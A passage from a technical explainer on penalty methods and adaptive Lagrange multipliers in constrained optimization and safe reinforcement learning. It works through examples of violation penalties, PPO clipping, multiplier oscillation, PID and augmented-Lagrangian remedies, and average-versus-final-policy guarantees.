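Unlike a fixed weight, a violation penalty applies only to cost above the limit. In Problem B, a fixed weight of 0.1 rules out the risky action. Suppose instead that the penalty is 0.1 for each unit of expected cost above the limit of 25. The agent then gains 0.09 of reward for each unit up to the limit and has a net loss of 0.01 for each unit beyond it. The best policy takes the risky action a quarter of the time, which is the constrained solution.

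The word "penalty" also causes confusion in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Zeng and Zhang (2018), in *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization*, call one version of PPO an exterior penalty method, which is another name for a violation penalty. But that version subtracts a multiple of any difference between the new policy and the old one, however small. It therefore uses a weight, which the algorithm adjusts during training.

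How well a violation penalty works depends on its slope at the limit, its growth far beyond the limit, and whether it has flat stretches.

### Slope at the limit

The most common violation penalty grows with the square of the excess. Textbooks usually include a factor of one half, so a given ρ has half the effect it had in the first section's formula. For x above 1, Problem A becomes:

maximize −(x − 2)² − (ρ/2)·(x − 1)²

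The slope of this expression is zero at x = 1 + 2/(2 + ρ), which is above 1 for every finite ρ. An absolute-value penalty, ρ·max(0, x − 1), grows in proportion to the excess. With this penalty, the minimum is at x = 2 − ρ/2 when ρ is below 2, and at exactly x = 1 when ρ is 2 or more.

| Strength ρ | x with the squared penalty | x with the absolute-value penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.667 | 1.5 |
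| 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.167 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.020 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.002 | 1 |

At x = 1 the objective is still rising with slope 2, while the squared penalty has slope zero. Any small enough step past the limit therefore raises the objective by more than it raises the penalty. The best x is where the penalty's slope, ρ times the excess, equals the objective's slope. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* derives the general estimate that the excess is about λ*/ρ. For Problem A with ρ = 100, the estimate is 0.02 and the true excess is 0.0196.

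A designer who knew λ* could cancel the excess by tightening the limit used in the penalty. At strength 10, a limit of 0.8 gives x = 1 exactly. The next section covers methods that estimate the necessary shift during training by combining a quadratic term with an adaptive multiplier.

The absolute-value penalty has slope ρ once x passes the limit. If ρ is larger than λ*, every small step beyond the limit adds more penalty than it improves the objective. Such a penalty is exact, meaning that a single optimization at a finite strength can give the constrained solution. The textbook also proves that a smooth function of the violation, with its minimum at zero violation, cannot be exact in general, so an exact penalty of this kind needs a corner at the limit. The smooth function's slope is zero at zero violation, so the objective's slope would also have to be zero at the solution, and at an active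 limit it usually is not.

The corner makes it harder for the search to settle on the solution. Suppose we solve Problem A using gradient steps of size 0.01 and an absolute-value penalty of strength 10. Below the limit, each step raises x by about 0.02. Just above it, the slope is about −8, so the next step lowers x by 0.08. The search then climbs for four steps, crosses the limit and drops again, so about one update in five breaks the limit. At strength 100, the drop is 0.98, which takes x down to about 0.03, and the search needs more than 30 steps to climb back. Both strengths have the same exact solution, but the stronger penalty keeps the search much further from it on average. Smaller steps shrink these swings.

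### When a finite strength is enough

By the exact-penalty theorem in *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a strict local solution x* that satisfies the usual first-order conditions is also a local solution of the absolute-value version when the penalty strength exceeds the largest multiplier in absolute value. At a strength exactly equal to that multiplier's absolute value, other solutions may tie with x*, much as they do under a fixed weight of 0.09 in Problem B.

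In *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, Burke (1991) traces the idea to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967. It extended the "big-M" method, which solves linear problems by penalizing violations very heavily. Burke presents a theorem that a finite penalty strength is enough near a solution if and only if the problem is "calm" there, meaning that a small relaxation of the limit improves the nearby objective by at most some fixed multiple of the relaxation.

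The problem of maximizing x subject to x² ≤ 0 lacks this property. Only x = 0 is allowed. Relaxing the limit to 0.0001 permits x = 0.01, a gain 100 times as large as the relaxation, and this ratio grows without bound as the relaxation shrinks. The penalized objective x − ρx² is highest at x = 1/(2ρ), so no finite penalty strength ρ gives x = 0. Such problems are unusual. Burke cites a result that, under mild conditions, almost every small shift of the limit gives a calm problem.

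### Growth far beyond the limit

Exactness guarantees only a local solution, so it does not rule out a better score far outside the allowed set. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* gives an example in which the score improves forever:

minimize −5x₁² + x₂² subject to x₁ = 1

The solution is (1, 0). A squared penalty adds (ρ/2)·(x₁ − 1)² to the loss, so the coefficient of x₁² becomes ρ/2 − 5. When ρ is below 10, this coefficient is negative and the objective outgrows the penalty, so an optimizer would keep lowering the loss without bound as it moved x₁ away from 1. When ρ is exactly 10, the x₁² terms cancel and leave −10x₁, which also has no minimum.

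When the penalty strength ρ is above 10, there is a minimum at x₁ = ρ/(ρ − 10). This gives x₁ = 11 at strength 11, 2 at strength 20 and 1.1 at strength 110. A strength that barely prevents the escape can therefore still leave a large violation.

The absolute-value penalty does worse on this problem, even though it is exact. The multiplier has size 10, so for any strength above 10 the point (1, 0) is a local minimum. But the penalty grows only linearly in x₁, more slowly than 5x₁², so the penalized problem is unbounded at every strength. At strength 20, a search by small steps finds the solution if x₁ starts between −2 and 2, and diverges if it starts outside that range.

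An agent with a bounded reward cannot exceed the limit by an infinite amount, but it can still exceed it by as much as the environment permits. In Problem B, an absolute-value penalty of strength 0.08 leaves a net gain of 0.01 for each unit of cost beyond the limit, so the best policy always takes the risky action, as it does under a fixed weight that is too low.

To guard against such escapes, the textbook recommends that the software increase the penalty's strength if the violation is not shrinking quickly enough or the search appears to diverge. The software may also have to return to an earlier starting point.

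### Side effects of a strong penalty

Starting with a very large strength would avoid most of these problems, but it makes the penalized problem harder to solve. In the textbook example at strength 1,010, the minimum is at x₁ = 1.01, and the loss has a curvature of 1,000 along x₁ and 2 along x₂. Gradient descent needs a step size below 0.002 to keep x₁ from diverging. With a step size that small, x₂ shrinks by less than 0.4% per step and takes more than 1,100 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value.

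Numerical analysts call a problem ill-conditioned if its curvatures differ this much. The difference grows with ρ because the penalty increases the curvature only in directions that change the violation. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* notes that several standard optimizers perform poorly on such problems. Newton's method can handle the unequal curvatures, but each step relies on a quadratic approximation that is accurate only in a small region. Practitioners usually solve the problem with a moderate ρ first, then increase ρ by a factor of perhaps 1.5 or 10 and continue from the previous solution.

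Increasing the penalty's strength without limit does not guarantee an allowed solution. The squared-penalty method approaches the constrained solution if the optimizer finds the best point overall at every strength, but practical optimizers usually find only points where small changes no longer help. The textbook proves that the method may then approach an infeasible stationary point, which is a forbidden point where small changes cannot reduce the violation.

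Suppose a constraint requires x³ − 3x + 3 to be at most 0. This holds for x below about −2.1, but the expression also has a local minimum at x = 1, where it equals 1. A strong penalty for exceeding the limit moves any search that starts above x = −1 towards x = 1, and strengthening the penalty only holds it there more firmly. To reach the allowed values of x, the search would first have to increase the violation.

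A designer who sees a lasting violation can double ρ to test whether the penalty's finite strength is the cause. If it is, and the penalty is squared, the excess should fall by about half. If the excess hardly changes, either the search is stuck or the limit is impossible to meet.

### Flat stretches

A yes/no penalty subtracts the same amount for any violation, however large. With a penalty of 3 in Problem A, x = 1 scores −1 and x = 2 scores −3, so the penalized score is highest at the right solution, x = 1. Gradient steps still fail to find it, because a constant penalty doesn't change the slope. A search that starts at x = 0 loses 3 points when it steps over the limit, but it keeps following the slope of the objective to x = 2 and stays there.

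Capping a penalty causes the same problem further from the limit. An absolute-value penalty of strength 4, capped at 2, sends the search back toward x = 1 if x is between 1 and 1.5. Beyond 1.5 the penalty is constant, so the search again goes to x = 2. A method that compares the scores of distant candidates could still find x = 1, but neural networks are usually trained with gradients.

In reinforcement learning, the flat stretch appears when the designer applies the yes/no test to the expected cost. In Problem B, expected costs of 26 and 100 then get the same penalty, and the reward is higher at 100. A yes/no cost for single events, such as one unit per collision, causes no flat stretch, because the expected number of collisions changes smoothly with the policy.

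PPO contains a well-known flat stretch, although its limit is on how far a policy changes rather than on a cost. PPO reuses each batch of data for several updates, which works only while the new policy stays close to the one that collected the data. For each recorded action, let r be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Let A be the action's advantage, an estimate of how much better it is than the old policy's average. The version in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) maximizes the average of

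min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" moves a value outside the range to the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, the score for a good action rises until r reaches 1.2 and is constant beyond that. The paper explains that clipping removes the incentive to move r outside the range.

But it provides no incentive to return. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out that an update can push a ratio further out even after that action's own gradient has vanished. The gradients of other actions can point the same way, and some optimizers carry over momentum from earlier steps. Wang and colleagues derived a condition under which this happens and found that it held in 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. On almost all tasks, some ratios exceeded 4, when the intended maximum was 1.2. Ratios above 4 are also well outside the range of 0.5 to 2 within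 which *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) considers the change in policy effectively limited.

The minimum in the formula prevents a second flat stretch. If a good action has become much less likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, whose gradient makes the action more likely again. Wang and colleagues also tried clipping without the minimum, and that version performed extremely badly.

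They remove the remaining flat stretch by reversing the slope outside the range, which amounts to an absolute-value penalty on the excess. For a single action, any reversed slope puts the best r at the edge of the range, but their guarantee for the whole policy requires the slope to grow without bound.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, replace clipping with a quadratic penalty:

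r·A − (|A|/2ε)·(r − 1)²

For a good action, this expression is highest at r = 1 + ε, and for a bad one at r = 1 − ε. A quadratic penalty can place the maximum at the limit here because the algorithm has an estimate of the objective's slope, A, and scales the penalty to match. The penalty starts at r = 1, so it also slows changes inside the permitted range. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same formula in a method that plans control actions by sampling.

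*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on language models. On mathematics problems, training with clipping became unstable when each batch was reused about 8 times, and in most configurations it collapsed by 16 times. The quadratic version stayed stable for longer and reached similar accuracy, but its reward rose more slowly at first. In a separate experiment on following instructions, the quadratic version raised a length-corrected preference score from 7.25 to 11.26 but lowered another preference score from 21.8 to 20.1.

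Wang and colleagues found that clipping still restrains the policy, though not strictly. They also report that it usually works better than a plain penalty on policy change, whose strength is hard to set across tasks.

### Penalties on cost in reinforcement learning

P3O, an earlier algorithm for CMDPs, uses an absolute-value penalty on expected cost. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, note that it relies on a large enough strength, which can amplify errors in the estimated gradients. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, criticize the sudden start of such penalties, which they consider a cause of unstable training near the limit. Their algorithm, IP3O, begins to act before the cost reaches the limit. If z is the cost minus the limit, the penalty is

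- ρ·z when z is zero or positive
- ρ·α·(exp(z/α) − 1) when z is negative

The second line is negative, so it rewards slack. The reward levels off at ρα, which keeps the agent from seeking more and more slack at the expense of its task. The two lines have the same slope at the limit, so the penalty has no corner there.

Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that this penalty gives the constrained solution whenever ρ is at least as large as the largest multiplier. Problem B is a counterexample. The penalty has slope ρ on both sides of the limit, so if ρ is greater than λ*, lowering the cost slightly below the limit improves the score. The best expected cost is 25 − α·ln(ρ/λ*). Hazra and colleagues used a strength of 20, a limit of 25 and three values of α, which would give these results in Problem B:

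| α | Best expected cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.5 | 3.20 |
| 0.5 | 22.3 | 3.01 |
| 1.0 | 19.6 | 2.76 |

The constrained solution has a reward of 3.25. According to the paper's supplement, the penalty still changes the policy inside the limit and so restricts the reward. In effect, α sets a safety margin, but its size also depends on λ*, which the designer usually does not know.

The experiments are consistent with this reading. Hazra and colleagues set α to 0.5 on running and swimming robots and to 1.0 on a second group of tasks, and IP3O had the smallest violations overall among the methods they compared. On navigation tasks they set α to 0.1, and the agents earned more reward but often broke the limit. In a separate test on two of the running robots, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 also led to more reward and frequent violations, while raising it above 0.5 made little further difference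 to safety. They did not compare IP3O with an absolute-value penalty on a tightened limit, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the smooth start and how much from the margin.

Another algorithm, EPO, sets its violation penalty with a separate neural network. Belouadah and colleagues tested it on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25. On the four navigation tasks, its cost was close to the limit, between 24.2 and 25.2. On the five movement tasks, its cost was between 10.9 and 19.2, even though in theory a violation penalty has no effect below the limit. Large corrections after each violation, like the drops in Problem A at strength 100, may explain these lower costs.

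The unused cost may have reduced performance on some tasks. On Ant, a four-legged robot, EPO had a cost of 13.9 and a return (total reward) of about 2,755. The method of Belouadah and colleagues, CSPO, reached 3,232 at a cost of 24.5. CSPO combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty that becomes weaker where the cost changes steeply. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the pattern was the reverse:

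| Method | Cost on Hopper | Return |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 24.4 | 1,255 |
| EPO | 12.1 | 1,340 |
| CSPO | 7.1 | 1,692 |

The agent with the lowest cost earned the most, so a large gap below the limit does not by itself show that a penalty was too strong.

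## Adaptive multipliers and why they oscillate

The right settings for a violation penalty depend on λ*, which a designer rarely knows in advance. An adaptive multiplier searches for it during training. Each round has four steps:

1. Improve the policy by one or more gradient steps on the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Run the new policy and measure its average cost.
3. Add η·(cost − d) to λ.
4. If λ is now negative, set it to zero.

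The multiplier λ stops changing only when the cost equals the limit, or when λ is zero and the cost is below the limit. So if training settles, it settles at a point that satisfies the constraint.

The rule's weakness is delay. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past excesses. By the time the policy gets back to the limit, λ has accumulated every violation along the way and is too high. It comes down only after the policy has spent time below the limit, and then it tends to fall too far. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that control engineers know this rule as integral control. When they trained a simulated four-legged robot with it, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

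### Training as a weight on a spring

Suppose a learner solves Problem A with very small gradient steps, and let k set how fast the multiplier moves relative to x. With x′ and λ′ for the rates of change during training, the updates become:

x′ = −2(x − 2) − λ

λ′ = k·(x − 1)

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives x″ + 2x′ + k·(x − 1) = 0. This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with stiffness k and friction 2. Trying solutions in which x − 1 is proportional to e^(st) leads to

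s² + 2s + k = 0, so s = −1 ± √(1 − k)

For k above 1, the square root is imaginary and x swings around the limit, while the swings shrink in proportion to e^(−t). The table shows what happens if training starts at the unconstrained optimum, x = 2, with λ = 0:

| k | Lowest x | Highest λ | Time until x stays within 0.01 of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 90 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 3.68 | 4.5 |

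A slow multiplier avoids the swings, but x then exceeds the limit for almost all of training. At k = 10, λ peaks at 3.68 just as x returns to 1. Because λ is still above λ* = 2 at that point, x keeps falling to 0.65. Raising k further makes the swings faster and deeper, but they still shrink only like e^(−t).

This analysis comes from *Constrained Differential Optimization* (Platt and Barr, 1987). Platt and Barr showed that for any problem written as a minimization, the friction is the curvature of the loss plus λ times the curvature of the constraint function. If this friction is positive in every direction and the search stays bounded, the system loses energy until it comes to rest at a solution. The friction of 2 in Problem A comes entirely from the curvature of (x − 2)².

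### Problems with no friction

If the objective is simply x, with the same limit of 1, there is no curvature. The equations become x′ = 1 − λ and λ′ = k·(x − 1), which lead to

s² + k = 0

The swings now never die out. If training starts with x at the limit and λ = 0, x swings up to 1/√k above and below the limit, while λ swings between 0 and 2. A faster multiplier makes the swings in x smaller but doesn't change the size of those in λ.

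Real training takes finite steps, which make the swings grow. If x and λ update simultaneously with step sizes η and ηk, each step multiplies the size of the swings by √(1 + η²k). With η = 0.1 and k = 1, a full cycle takes about 63 steps, and its swings are about 37% larger than those of the previous cycle. The floor at λ = 0 eventually stops the growth, but the swings continue.

*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) recommends alternating updates instead, in which the step in x already uses the new λ. Alternating updates need no extra evaluations of the objective or the cost, and in this example they keep the swings at a constant size if η²k is below 4.

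A CMDP has the same linear structure if we describe a policy by its state-action frequencies, meaning how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so neither has any curvature. A learner usually adjusts the parameters of a neural network instead, and the network's curvature can add or remove damping.

Problem B is an extreme case, because the best policy always takes the risky action when λ is below 0.09 and never takes it when λ is above 0.09. Suppose the learner finds the best policy in every round, starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.001. A round with the risky policy raises λ by 0.075, and a round with the safe policy lowers it by 0.025. After two risky rounds, training repeats a cycle of three safe rounds and one risky round. Over a cycle, the average cost is 25 and the average reward is 3.25, the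 same as in the constrained solution, but each individual policy has a cost of 0 or 100. A smaller η does not help, because λ still rises three times as fast as it falls. Whether this matters depends on which policy the designer deploys.

Friction can even be negative. In the cosine example with ε = 0.6, the equation at the constrained solution is s² − 1.25s + 0.64k = 0, so any small swing grows whatever the value of k. This is why plain multiplier updates failed on that example.

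### Two ways to add friction

One remedy is to add the current excess, times a constant K, to the accumulated total:

λ = accumulated total + K·(x − 1)

Engineers call the new part a proportional term, and the combination PI control. The multiplier now starts to fall while x is still returning to the limit, instead of peaking when x gets there. The equation for Problem A becomes

s² + (2 + K)s + k = 0

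With the linear objective, the characteristic equation is s² + Ks + k = 0. At k = 10, a K of about 4.3 stops the oscillation in Problem A, and a K of about 6.3 stops it with the linear objective.

The other remedy leaves the multiplier's update alone and adds a squared penalty to the policy's score. This is the augmented Lagrangian:

maximize f(x) − λ·(g(x) − d) − (ρ/2)·(g(x) − d)²

For Problem A, this gives the same equation as the proportional term, with ρ in place of K. Platt and Barr used it on a decoding task with a linear objective, where plain multipliers produced undamped oscillations. A strength of 0.2 damped them for both 5 × 5 and 20 × 20 grids, as did strengths from 0.02 to 2. For an inequality limit, the standard version stops rewarding or penalizing slack beyond λ/ρ.

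The augmented Lagrangian also removes the lasting excess over the limit that a squared penalty leaves. Completing the square shows that its two constraint terms amount to a squared penalty with the limit tightened by λ/ρ. In Problem A at ρ = 10 and λ = 2, the tightened limit is 0.8, the same limit that made the squared penalty give x = 1 in the previous section. The updates to λ produce this shift during training.

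The classical version is the method of multipliers. In each round, the optimizer fully solves the penalized problem, then adds ρ times the excess to λ. For Problem A at ρ = 10, the excess is 0.167 after the first round, 0.028 after the second and 0.005 after the third. A squared penalty alone would need a strength of about 430 to get the excess that low. *Multiplier Methods* (Bertsekas, 1976) compared the two methods on a two-variable problem, doubling the strength each round. The penalty method took 16 rounds and the method of multipliers took 7.

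Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) proved in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that the two remedies, PI control and the augmented Lagrangian, produce the same sequence of solutions if the constraint is an equality and each round has a single gradient step, given matching settings and starting values. For inequalities the sequences can differ, but under standard conditions both methods can settle on the same solutions.

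The equivalence fails if the learner takes many steps per round. In Problem B, PI control still keeps the multiplier constant within a round, so a fully optimized policy still takes the risky action always or never. With an augmented Lagrangian, the policy's score is a curved function of its expected cost. At ρ = 0.01 and λ = 0, the best policy has an expected cost of 34, which exceeds the limit by 9. Adding 0.01 × 9 to λ gives exactly 0.09, and the next policy has a cost of 25. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien therefore recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian for training with several steps per round.

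### How much friction to add

The required amount depends on the solution, which the designer does not yet know. In the cosine example, the total friction is positive only when K exceeds (1 − ε²)^(−3/2), which is about 2 for ε = 0.6 and about 33 for ε = 0.95.

A very large K slows the final stage of convergence and requires small gradient steps. In Problem A with k = 10 and K = 98, the excess quickly falls to about 0.02, the amount a squared penalty of strength 98 would leave. The accumulated total then takes about 23 units of time to remove nine tenths of that excess, and gradient steps must stay below about 0.02 to be stable. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest raising K gradually, as practitioners do with the strength of a squared penalty.

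Noise is another reason for restraint, because a proportional term passes measurement errors straight into λ. In Problem B with K = 0.01, the usual scatter in a cost averaged over 100 runs shifts λ by about 0.043, nearly half of λ*. Sohrabi and colleagues had this problem when training a classifier to give positive answers equally often across ten groups. The multipliers were unstable until the team applied the proportional term to a moving average of the violation. Training accuracy was then 92.4%, compared with 89% for plain updates, although every run ended with a largest violation of about 1.7%.

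Momentum, the usual way to speed up gradient methods, does not help here. Sohrabi and colleagues proved that ordinary momentum on the multiplier is a form of PI control with a negative K, so it removes friction. In another experiment, they trained an 18-layer image classifier and limited the active share of each layer to 30%. They also tested a rule that resets a multiplier to zero as soon as its limit holds:

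| Multiplier update | Final active share relative to the limit, across layers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.8 to 5.2 points below | 84.1% |
| Plain with resets | 0 to 1.2 points above | 85.3% |
| PI control, K = 8 | 1.7 points below to 0.1 above | 86.2% |

Plain updates removed almost all of some layers because the multipliers had grown too large before the limits were met. Resets prevent this, but they discard a multiplier value that the solution needs if the limit is binding. With PI control, one value of K worked for every layer. In a related test with a single limit on the whole network, setting K too high left the active share above the limit.

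*Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2023) applies the augmented Lagrangian to PPO. The paper derives that the violation near the solution is about (λ* − λ)/ρ, so a larger ρ reduces the violation caused by a lagging multiplier. It compares the method with seven others on eight simulated robot tasks. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 25, the new method's return was 23.6, compared with 16.2 for plain multipliers and 11.3 for PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier. All three average costs were below 25, but the 95% interval for the new method's cost was 24.3 ± 19.7, so the evidence that it meets the limit is weak. On a running humanoid, the three methods' returns were within 1% of each other.

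### Derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues added a third part to the multiplier, which responds to how fast the cost is changing. The result is PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P·(cost − d) + K_I·(accumulated excess) + K_D·(recent rise in cost))

A derivative term that responded to both rises and falls in cost would change the equation for Problem A to (1 + K_D)s² + 2s + k = 0. This makes the weight on the spring heavier but adds no friction, so the swings become slower and last longer. The version in the formula ignores falls, so it slows the policy's approach to the limit without slowing its return after a violation.

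The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks where robots earn reward for reaching goals or pressing buttons and incur costs for touching hazards. Stooke and colleagues tried a wide range of values for K_I on four tasks, with and without a proportional term. They added up all violations over training and averaged each result over four runs. The proportional term reduced total violations on all four tasks for values of K_I below 0.1. A K_I of 0.1 also suppressed the cost swings without the proportional term, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the reward. In separate tests, the derivative term removed the initial overshoot. It also slowed the rise in cost after they raised a limit from 10 to 35 midway through training.

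The designer has to choose three settings for PID control, and Stooke and colleagues tuned theirs by hand. The right values also depend on the units of the reward. If every reward is ten times as large, λ* is too, and all the settings have to grow with it. Stooke and colleagues used a simple correction, rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. Learning curves were then nearly identical when they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. The benefit of PID control may not carry over to every task, since *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference from plain multipliers even after considerable tuning.

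### Estimating and cancelling disturbances

During training, the influences on the cost keep changing as the policy learns new ways to earn reward. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) borrows active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats all these influences as one unknown disturbance. An estimator infers the disturbance from recent costs, and the multiplier compensates for it.

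Their method also introduces the limit gradually, through a target that starts at the policy's current cost and falls smoothly to d. This keeps the multiplier from building up to a large value early in training. By design, the method allows some early violations.

When Zhang and colleagues substitute the estimator into the update, they get a rule with proportional, integral and derivative terms in the gap between the cost and the moving target, plus a correction for the target's acceleration. It differs from ordinary PID control mainly in the target and in a procedure that sets the estimator's speed from measured changes in cost. Their theorem on smaller errors and shorter delays compares ADRC only with integral control.

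They tested the three kinds of multiplier with four learning algorithms on two tasks, one in which a car pushes a box and one in which a race car drives to goals. The table gives the share of training in which the cost was above the limit, for the cases where ADRC did best and worst:

| Case | Plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, pushing a box | 54.9% | 44.8% | 29.1% |
| TD3, driving to goals | 75.3% | 73.3% | 71.2% |

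TRPO and TD3 are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. ADRC violated the constraint for the smallest share of training in all eight combinations, but even its lowest share was more than a quarter.

Both new parts seem to matter. In a separate test with PPO on the driving task, the share was 33% for the full method, 65% without the moving target, 54% without the estimator and 79% for PID control. But the method still needs tuning. Changing one of its gains from 1 to 0.01 lowered the share from 70% to 20% on the same task.

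### A separate multiplier for each state

A single multiplier gives the constraint the same weight for every starting state. If the limit must hold for each starting state separately, each needs its own multiplier, and a continuous state space would need infinitely many. Some methods therefore train a second neural network to output the multiplier for a given state.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that using a network to output a multiplier for each state makes oscillation worse. The network gives similar states similar outputs, so when the multiplier overshoots near a hazard, it also rises in safe states nearby. When the policy changes and stops visiting a hazardous state, further training can erase the high multiplier there, even though the hazard remains. A gradient step on the network's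 parameters also does not change each multiplier by the amount the update rule prescribes.

Their method, ALaM, adds a squared penalty to the policy's score. It also computes a target for each multiplier's updated value, max(0, λ + ρ·excess), and trains the multiplier network to predict these targets by ordinary regression. This network updates once every 200 policy steps.

The experiments compared ALaM with seven other methods on eight tasks, using five random seeds and four million environment steps. ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost, and its training curves fluctuated much less than those of an ordinary multiplier network. Replacing the regression with gradient steps brought back some oscillation, which suggests that the squared penalty accounted for only part of the improvement. The trained network also gave higher multipliers ahead of a fast-moving robot, which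 needs more distance to brake.

The convergence proof assumes that the reward is concave and the constraint function convex in the policy, and that the networks can represent every function exactly. Neural-network policies generally do not satisfy these conditions. In the experiments, the cost limit was also above the strict requirement of zero, to keep the policies from becoming too cautious.

### Limits that no policy can meet

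An accumulated total also causes problems if the limits conflict or are too strict. Platt and Barr give the example of requiring both x = 0 and x = 1. The search reaches a compromise value between the two, but the multipliers grow without bound in opposite directions.

In Problem B, suppose a fault raises the cost of the safe action from 0 to 30. The agent soon takes only the safe action, but even that exceeds the limit by 5. With η = 0.001, λ rises by 0.005 per round and reaches about 50 after 10,000 rounds. Once the fault is repaired, the cost is 25 below the limit, so λ falls by only 0.025 per round. The agent will avoid the risky action for about 2,000 more rounds, although it could take that action a quarter of the time without exceeding the limit.

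None of the remedies above removes this problem, because each still accumulates violations. Stooke and colleagues divide the policy's score by 1 + λ, which keeps a large multiplier from causing huge policy steps but does not stop the multiplier from growing. Platt and Barr suggest capping the multiplier. A multiplier at its cap acts as a fixed weight, so a cap below λ* allows a lasting violation even when the limit is achievable. Dai and colleagues observed that an existing algorithm with a capped multiplier stopped oscillating but became less suited to meeting its limit.

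If the limit is impossible to meet or the search is stuck, λ keeps rising during training while the cost stays level above the limit.

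## Guarantees for the average policy and for the final policy

In Problem B, an adaptive multiplier settled into a cycle of three safe rounds and one risky one. No single policy in that cycle solves the problem, but the average of its policies does. Most convergence theorems for primal-dual methods guarantee that this kind of average, a mixture policy that draws one of the training policies at random, comes close to the best allowed reward and nearly meets the limit. These theorems do not cover the last policy, which is usually the only one designers deploy.

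### Why the average meets the limit

The guarantee on cost holds because λ accumulates past excesses and the floor at zero can only raise it. If λ starts at zero, then after K rounds

average cost − d ≤ λ/(ηK)

where λ is the value after the last round. As long as λ stays bounded, the average excess shrinks in proportion to 1/K. In the Problem B cycle, η was 0.001 and λ never rose above 0.15, so the average cost over 1,000 rounds is at most 25.15. The bound puts no restriction on the cost of any single round.

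Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, give two reasons why designers rarely deploy the mixture. Designers would have to store every policy from training, and the limit would hold only on average over the random draw. The second problem depends on how often the draw happens. If the agent in Problem B draws a new policy before each run, it behaves exactly like the constrained solution. If a manufacturer draws once for each robot it sells, a quarter of the robots will take the risky action every time.

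Averaging the policies' parameters is not a substitute, as Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a policy for Problem B has one parameter θ and takes the risky action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Three policies with θ = −6 and one with θ = 6 have an average cost of about 25. A policy with their average parameter, −3, has a cost of only 4.7. In a problem with few states, a designer can instead average the state-action frequencies and compute a single policy from the averages. Finding network parameters that reproduce those averages is much harder.

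### Error cancellation

The first section mentioned training on Problem B that alternates between expected costs of 0 and 50. In full, the example looks like this:

| Policy | Cost | Cost minus limit | Excess above the limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never risky | 0 | −25 | 0 | 1 |
| Risky half the time | 50 | 25 | 25 | 5.5 |
| Average | 25 | 0 | 12.5 | 3.25 |

The average cost and reward both match the constrained solution, but the mean excess is 12.5, half the limit itself.

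Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) called this effect "error cancellations" in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. They studied regret, which is a learner's total shortfall in reward or excess in cost over K episodes, compared with the best allowed policy. Weak regret adds up all the errors, so negative ones offset positive ones, while strong regret adds up only the positive ones. In the alternating example, the weak regret for cost is zero after every pair of episodes, but the strong regret grows by 25 per pair.

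Efroni and colleagues proved that two algorithms based on linear programming have strong regret of order √K. These algorithms solve a full constrained problem in every episode, which takes too much computation when there are many states. For methods with multipliers, which need less computation, they could bound only the weak regret. They believed this difference came from the methods themselves and left open whether anyone could prove a stronger bound.

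*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* gave a bound on strong regret in 2023, but for a method whose policy updates require a lot of computation. Müller and colleagues then gave the first such bound for an efficient primal-dual method, using the regularization described below. Their method's strong regret over K episodes grows at most like K^0.93, so the share of episodes that exceed the limit by more than any fixed amount shrinks to zero as K grows.

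The bound is weak in practice. The average excess may shrink only like K^(−0.07), so halving it could take about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times under a √K bound. Müller and colleagues simulated the method with hand-picked settings on a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and it did better than its bound guarantees. The plain primal-dual method kept breaking the limit, and changing its learning rate altered the speed of the swings but not their size. It also had lower weak regret, so comparing the two by weak regret alone would have ranked the less safe method higher.

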